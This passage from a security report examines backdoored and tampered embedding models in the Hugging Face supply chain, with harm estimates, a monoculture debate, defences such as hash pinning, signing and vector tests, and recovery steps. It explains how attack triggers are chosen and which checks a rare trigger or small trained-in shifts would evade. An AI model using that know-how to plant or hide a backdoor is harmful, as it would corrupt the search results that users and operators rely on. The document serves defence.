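A lookalike with a backdoor in its weights would be harder to find. *DisarmRAG* (2025), a paper on attacks against retrieval models, considers an attacker who openly publishes such a model and promotes it until people adopt it. A good score on a public benchmark might be enough to attract a few thousand users, though that would take much longer than 13 days.

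### From reach to harm

Many systems that load a malicious file suffer no harm from it. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that Axios was present in about 80% of cloud and code environments, and that Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of affected environments. One of the two malicious LiteLLM versions ran its code as soon as someone installed it, while the other ran it only if a program used a particular part of the library. Some of the 119,000 downloads therefore probably caused no harm.

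A backdoor in the weights has to meet more conditions. Someone must rely on the search results, the trigger must occur in a query, and for many attacks the collection must contain text that suits the attacker. The expected number of harmed deployments is roughly

$$H=R\,u\,t\,o$$

where $R$ is the reach, $u$ is the share of deployments whose results people rely on, $t$ is the share of those where the trigger occurs, and $o$ is the share of the remaining deployments that contain suitable text. Take the reach of 394,000 from the table and assume that $u$ is 20%, $t$ is 50% and $o$ is 10%. The attack then harms about 3,900 deployments, or 1% of those it reaches.

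The value of $o$ depends on the attacker's aim. The 10% applies to an attack that needs a suitable passage in the collection, such as making a support bot give a particular false answer. An attack that only hides useful passages doesn't need such a passage, so $o$ is 1 and the number of harmed deployments rises to 39,000. Xu and colleagues also built a backdoor that returns passages likely to make a language model keep searching, which wastes the victim's time and money without anyone adding text to the collection.

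A common trigger word would affect more systems than a rare phrase, but it would also be easier to find. If one query in 1,000 contained a common word such as "author", a system that handles 200 queries a day would have an 18% chance of receiving the trigger on any given day and a 99.8% chance within 30 days. Nearly every busy system would return some bad results, but 999 of every 1,000 queries would return normal ones, and a tester who tried common words might find the backdoor. A long, unusual phrase would be far harder to find, but ordinary users would almost never type it. It would be useful mainly against a public chatbot, where the attacker can type it, or against AI agents that read the attacker's text and put the phrase into their own searches.

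Multiplying the shares treats the conditions as independent, which they aren't. A public support bot takes queries from strangers and may also index their messages, so it is more likely than an internal search tool to meet several conditions at once. The 1% estimate could be too low for public systems and much too high for internal ones.

### Is it dangerous for so many systems to share a model?

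Security experts call a population of identical systems a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because the same attack could work on most of the world's computers. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper pointed out that spare computers protect a company against random faults but not against an attack that works on all of them, so limiting that damage requires different kinds of systems.

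all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is less dominant, with about 37% of downloads in the two main categories for embedding models. The worms that worried Geer and colleagues also passed from one computer to the next, whereas each deployment gets a model from a central source. Removing the file there stops new infections, unless the attack included code that spreads by itself.

Using a variety of models doesn't necessarily reduce the average damage. Suppose a million deployments all use one model, which has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. On average, attacks reach 10,000 deployments a year. If the deployments are split equally among ten models with the same 1% risk each, the average is still 10,000. The chance of at least one attack rises to 9.6%, but each attack reaches 100,000 deployments instead of a million. Smaller, more frequent attacks are still an improvement if a single large one would overwhelm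 the people who have to repair the damage.

The average changes if popularity affects the risk. Attackers gain more from compromising a popular model, so they may try harder. If that raises its annual risk to 3%, the average reach triples to 30,000. But more people watch a popular model. If that lowers the risk to 0.2%, the average falls to 2,000. The case for or against sharing a model therefore depends largely on which effect is stronger, and no data on embedding models show that.

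Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later became more sceptical of its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software have different firewalls, settings and updates. He also pointed out that diversity is expensive and that having two systems is little better than having one. A company may be safer if it uses a single system and protects it well.

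Some of this applies directly to retrieval systems, whose document collections, users and indexes differ. Those differences are why the estimate above puts harm so much lower than reach. A company that ran two embedding models would have to maintain two indexes and would double its chance of using a compromised model. Firewalls would do little to stop altered weights, because the file would come from the same site as legitimate downloads.

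*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the report of a workshop for the US Air Force, separates attacks by the weakness they exploit. It concludes that identical systems are safer against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can set up one configuration carefully, but more exposed to attacks that exploit software flaws. It also concludes that identical systems need some other defence against attacks that exploit misplaced trust.

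A compromised upload works mostly because programs accept whatever the repository supplies. Diversity among models helps if the attacker controls only one publisher's account, but not if the attacker controls the Hub or the huggingface_hub library, which deliver all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BGE and Qwen3-Embedding. The July intrusion into Hugging Face was a threat of the second kind, so switching from one popular model to another would not have made a company safer.

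A shared public model also helps attackers who don't tamper with the model itself, because they can adjust a passage against their own copy until it ranks highly. In *TROPT* (2026), ten such passages added to a collection of 8 million reached the top results with success rates of 72 to 76%. However, the method worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as on E5.

The LiteLLM case supports the claim that people watch popular files closely, at least when the attack involves code. PyPI received 13 user reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that first report. But the detection was partly luck. According to FutureSearch, a bug gave the attack away by making the malware start copies of itself until machines slowed down. A backdoor in an embedding model would produce no such symptom, so the model's millions of downloads would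 make it safer only if some users compared the weights with an older copy.

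## What would limit the spread?

The easiest protection is for a program to load one fixed version of a model and check that its files haven't changed. Users can set this up themselves, but few do. Changes to a handful of framework defaults and popular repositories would probably protect more systems. The table shows how each measure would work against three of the attacks from the previous section.

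| Measure | Change to the popular repository | Tampered framework copy | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pins a full commit hash | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| User compares files with stored hashes | Stops it | Stops it, if the hashes are older than the tampering | No effect |
| Company keeps an internal copy | Stops it | Stops it, if programs load the internal copy | Stops it only if staff must use approved models |
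| User refuses repository code | Stops most code, not altered weights | Same | Same |
| Framework ships a fixed revision and hash | Stops it for users of the default | Stops it, unless the attacker also alters the framework | No effect |
| Publisher uses short-lived upload tokens | Makes leaked tokens nearly useless | No effect | No effect |
| Publisher signs with its own key | Stops it, if users verify | Only if the framework maker signs too | Stops it, if users check who signed |
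| Hub holds changed weights for review | Stops it, if a reviewer notices | No effect outside the Hub | No effect |

None of these measures detects a backdoor that was in a model's first release.

### What can users do?

A developer pins a model by adding its full commit hash to the line that loads it:

```python
model = SentenceTransformer("sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
                            revision="<full commit hash>")
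```

A program that pins a model to a specific version still loads that version if an attacker later changes the repository, even when it has no copy saved on disk. Pinning takes almost no effort, but only 12% of projects did it in the code that Yasmin and colleagues collected in February 2024. The share may have risen since, though nobody seems to have published a newer count.

A program pinned to one model version still relies on the Hub to send the right files. A company can remove that reliance by storing a hash of each file and comparing it at every download. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares local files with the Hub's checksums. The command finds damaged downloads and files altered on the company's disk. But if an attacker has replaced both the file and its checksum on the Hub, a fresh download will pass the test, so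 the company needs its own hashes from a date it trusts.

Many companies could keep internal copies of the models they use, which would also protect them against deleted repositories and abandoned account names. A copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes up only 91 megabytes. The main drawback is that someone has to decide which models to admit and when to update them. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal for signed models, ralphbean describes a model moving from the Hub into a company's registry, where the company can add its own signature. There don't seem to be figures on how many companies keep such copies.

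Refusing repository code means leaving `trust_remote_code` off and accepting only safetensors weights. Users of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, E5 and BGE can do this and keep their models, while users of the newer GTE models would have to switch. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined how public projects load models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. They found 261 places where the developer had omitted or disabled an available protection against harmful files, and 272 where the loading function offered none. In another 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed repository code.

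Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 Python files load models, and none of the patterns they found included checking a hash or the publisher's identity. Before loading, many programs checked only which model to use or whether a copy was already on disk. The method looks for common patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that do verify the hash or publisher. Only 3 of the 817 projects mainly used Sentence Transformers, so the results are weak evidence about retrieval in particular.

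#### Why pinning also delays fixes

Pinning a program to one version of a model blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose an attacker alters a model on Monday, a company pins the newest version on Tuesday, and the maintainers restore the original on Thursday. The company's program keeps loading the altered weights until someone edits the hash in its code. Developers who pin software packages can get automatic warnings about known flaws from tools such as GitHub's Dependabot, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

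Delayed updates to weights usually do little harm. A model from 2021 rarely needs an urgent fix, and better weights would require a new index anyway. Fixes to code are more urgent, but many come through the libraries. A company that pinned its model but upgraded Transformers promptly would have received the fix for the flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026.

A reasonable compromise is to review the pinned version every month and adopt only revisions that are at least a week old. Waiting a week would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for about two and a half hours, but it wouldn't avoid a backdoor that stays hidden for six months. The wait also helps only if someone else examines the new version during that week.

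### What can framework makers do?

Framework makers can put the commit hash and file hashes of their default model in their code, which would protect users who accept the default even if they don't know about it. The eleven defaults compared earlier came from only seven decisions, so a few maintainers could do more than a campaign aimed at thousands of developers. Adding the hashes would take a few lines of code, plus a new release whenever the model changes.

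LangChain4j and xberg already protect their users in similar ways, but Spring AI's documented default follows the "main" branch. The hash should be stored separately from the weights. If the weights are on a storage service and the hash is in a package users have already installed, an attacker has to compromise both. But an attacker who can publish a new version of the framework can also change the hash.

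Hugging Face could protect many frameworks at once through its download library. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects using Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and several other frameworks often rely on the same few Hub functions. The library could record a model's hash on first use and warn about later changes. This would help servers with a saved copy, but not containers that start every night with an empty disk, because they would have no earlier hash to compare.

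### What can publishers and the Hub do?

Publishers can make write access harder to steal by using two-factor authentication, which asks for a one-time code as well as a password. It is optional for individual users, according to Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*, and organisations can require it of all members only on a paid plan (Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*). Two-factor authentication protects against a stolen password but not a leaked access token, which a program uses without logging in.

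Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload models to Hugging Face from automated build systems without storing a token in those systems, according to *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The build system proves its identity and receives a token that lasts one hour and works for one repository, according to the release notes in *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0*. If the 655 write tokens that Lasso Security found in 2023 had been of this kind, almost all would have expired before anyone found them. Malicious code inside the build system could still request a token and publish within the hour. It isn't publicly known how many publishers of popular embedding models use this protection.

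#### Model signing

A signature lets users check that a model's files came from its publisher and haven't changed since. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file, including the tokenizer and configuration, and puts the hashes in a list.
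2. It signs the list with a private key and saves the result as a separate file.
3. The user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The protection a signature gives depends on who controls the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle in which the hub automatically signs each upload under the uploader's account. Publishers have no extra work, and a public log records each signature. Verification would fail if someone later altered the file in storage, but a thief who uploads through a stolen account would still get a valid signature. A key that the publisher keeps away from the hub would stop that thief, but the publisher has to guard it and users have to know which key to expect. Someone who uploads a lookalike model can also sign it, so a signature helps only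 users who check whose it is.

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. To verify one, a user has to find the exact version, download the model, signature and certificate separately, and run another command (NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*). Few people are likely to do this by hand. Google (2025) planned to build signing into hubs' uploads and machine-learning frameworks, but Sigstore still classed the signing tool as alpha software in October 2025 (*model-signing 1.1.1*).

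Hugging Face lets users sign individual changes to a repository (Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*). This helps show who made a change, since Git, the underlying version control system, lets people put someone else's name on one. But the signatures aren't checked automatically when someone downloads a model. When Hugging Face listed its fixes after the July 2026 intrusion, it didn't mention signing models or warning users about changed weights.

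A signature on a model's original files doesn't cover converted or quantized copies, because their files differ. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models in GGUF format and found that none recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor. Outsiders could probably check ONNX copies of embedding models in the same way if the makers published their exact settings.

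#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components, and an AI version can list a model's parent, training datasets and software. After an attack, it can show a company which of its systems used the affected model, but it doesn't stop the attack. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes a bill of materials from a signature, which shows who published the files, and from a provenance record, which describes how someone built them.

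The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that they record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof that it is true. A company could sign its list, but that would prove only who wrote it, and the list could still repeat a wrong parent from the Hub's model tree.

A useful list of a retrieval system's models would give each model's repository, commit hash, file hashes and download date, and name the indexes built with it. Few projects keep even a basic list. Yasmin and colleagues found that 21% of projects named all their models somewhere outside the source code, and none gave a version there. Among projects with more than one model, 13.5% had a complete list. Most of the work is keeping the list accurate, which software could do by recording each model as it loads.

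#### Warnings about changes

A change to model weights that have stayed the same for a year is unusual enough for the Hub to warn users, but a warning alone would come too late for many of them. In the earlier estimate with 20 requests a day per deployment, altered files in the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository reach about 312,000 deployments within an hour. The Hub could instead hold the new weights for a day and release them only if a second maintainer approves. That would delay genuine fixes by a day, and the second maintainer would need to compare the files instead of trusting a description such as "routine conversion". The Hub doesn't seem to have either feature.

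Hugging Face could also notify the owners of derivatives. Its *Models* page has let users filter by type of derivative since at least May 2026 (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). But Nguyen and colleagues found that security warnings on a flagged model don't carry over to its derivatives. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tunes. Scanners hadn't checked most of them, and only four had moved to safetensors. Notifications would take little effort but would miss derivatives with no recorded parent, which are roughly a third of the total if Chen and colleagues' results for text generators apply here.

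### Would 100 test texts catch a bad update?

An operator can also test what a model does. Before an update, the operator encodes 100 fixed texts and stores the vectors. Afterwards the new model encodes the same texts, and a program computes the cosine similarity between each old vector $v_i$ and its replacement $v_i'$. It raises an alarm if

$$\min_i \cos(v_i,v_i')<0.9999$$

For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the stored vectors take about 154 kilobytes, and encoding the texts takes a fraction of a second. The similarity threshold of 0.9999 allows for tiny rounding differences between processors. For vectors of length 1, the distance between the old and new versions is $\sqrt{2-2\cos(v_i,v_i')}$, so a similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to a move of about 0.014. In the earlier two-document example, where A led by 0.01, the query had to move by at least 0.035 to change the order. A threshold of 0.999 would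 allow a move of 0.045, which could be enough to change it.

The test has to compare old vectors with new ones. The imaginary model that writes its two numbers in the opposite order turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.6, 0.8), a similarity of 0.96, and (0.96, 0.28) into (0.28, 0.96), a similarity of 0.54. Both trigger the alarm. Comparing the new vectors only with each other would miss the change, because their similarities to each other are the same as before.

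A test on random texts can easily miss a backdoor. If a share $p$ of ordinary texts contains the trigger, the chance that none of $n$ random test texts contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For a trigger that appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 100 texts will miss it 90% of the time. The operator would need about 3,000 texts for a 95% chance of including it, which would still take only a few seconds to test. But if the trigger is a phrase that ordinary users never type, no realistic sample will contain it.

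Xu and colleagues' altered models had slightly worse results, which suggests that adding a backdoor may also shift the vectors of ordinary texts a little. A strict threshold might catch these shifts, but an attacker could train the model to keep them small. The test texts should be private, since an attacker who knew them could leave their vectors unchanged.

| What changed | Comparison of file hashes | Test with 100 texts |
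|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped in another model's weights | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone added a backdoor with a rare trigger | Detects it | Probably misses it |
| Someone saved the same weights with a new file header | Raises a false alarm | Finds no change |
| A library update changed how pooling works | Misses it | Detects it |
| Nothing, but the first release had a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it |

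The two checks take little effort, so they can be used together. The hashes show that a file has changed, and the texts show whether the old index is still likely to work.

### More models, or a few well-guarded ones?

The earlier comparison of one model with ten assumed that an attack reaches every deployment of a model. The number it reaches also depends on how soon someone notices, and spreading deployments over more models leaves fewer people watching each one. Suppose again that a million deployments use one model, and that 100 of their operators look for suspicious changes. Each has a 5% chance per day of noticing an attack, so together they have a 99% chance of noticing it within a day. If ten models share the deployments and operators equally, the ten operators watching each model have a 40% chance per day and take about two and a half days on average.

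Assume also that each day a tenth of a model's deployments load the newest files, and that each model has a 1% chance of being attacked in a year.

| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments per model | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average time to discovery | 1 day | 2.5 days |
| Deployments reached by an average attack | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Average number reached per year | 1,000 | 2,500 |

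Under these assumptions, diversity makes each attack much smaller but raises the average yearly total. The comparison could reverse if attackers prefer popular models.

The argument about reviewers is weaker for changes that a hash comparison can catch, because an automated monitor could check a hundred repositories as easily as one. Human attention matters more for finding a backdoor in a first release, which has no older file to compare against.

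The available models are also less diverse than their number suggests. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the smallest English versions of E5 and GTE all descend from MiniLM. If MiniLM had a backdoor that survived the later training, a company that switched among these three models might keep it. Switching to Qwen3-Embedding would avoid that particular risk because it comes from a different line.

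The argument for relying on a few well-protected models is that protecting them would take little effort. Together, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, bge-small-en-v1.5 and BGE-M3 had about 340 million monthly downloads in mid-2026, roughly half the total for the two main categories of embedding models, so strict rules for three repositories would cover a large share of downloads. But most of the safeguards are currently optional or missing, so users of these models bear the risk of concentration without much of the protection that could justify it.

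Adding those guards looks better than persuading thousands of companies to change models, since each would have to build a new index. A company can still test a fallback model from a different line in advance, without running both models every day.

### How does a company recover?

If the attack ran code, the company should isolate the affected machines, replace any passwords and access keys they held, and rebuild the machines before restoring the model. If the attack changed only the weights, the company can start by finding out which programs loaded them.

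On a server with a saved copy, `hf cache ls --revisions` lists the stored revisions, and `hf cache rm` can delete the bad one. The command `hf cache prune`, however, could delete the clean older revision and keep the altered one. According to Hugging Face, it deletes every revision that no branch or tag refers to, and if the server hasn't contacted the Hub since it loaded the altered weights, its local record of "main" still refers to them. Containers that have shut down leave no saved copy to inspect, so the company needs logs or a bill of materials to trace them.

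After restoring the original weights, the company has to repair its indexes. Suppose an index has ten million passages, the company adds 20,000 a day, and the program that encodes them used the altered model for three days. If each vector is labeled with the model's commit hash, the company can find the 60,000 affected passages and re-encode them in about 8 minutes on an ordinary processor. Without labels or reliable dates, it has to re-encode everything, which takes about 22 hours. Testing each stored vector wouldn't save time, because the test requires re-encoding the passage.

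The company also has to look for text the attacker added. In Liu and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, the false passages worked almost as well with the original embedding model, so restoring its weights would have helped very little.

Derivatives take longer to fix. The owner of a fine-tune has to find out when they downloaded the parent model. If they downloaded it during the attack, they have to train the fine-tune again from a clean copy. Anyone who built on that fine-tune then has to do the same, and every company that uses one of these models has to repair its own index.

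Recovery is hardest if the backdoor was in the first release, because there is no clean version to restore. Users then have to move to another model and re-encode all their documents.
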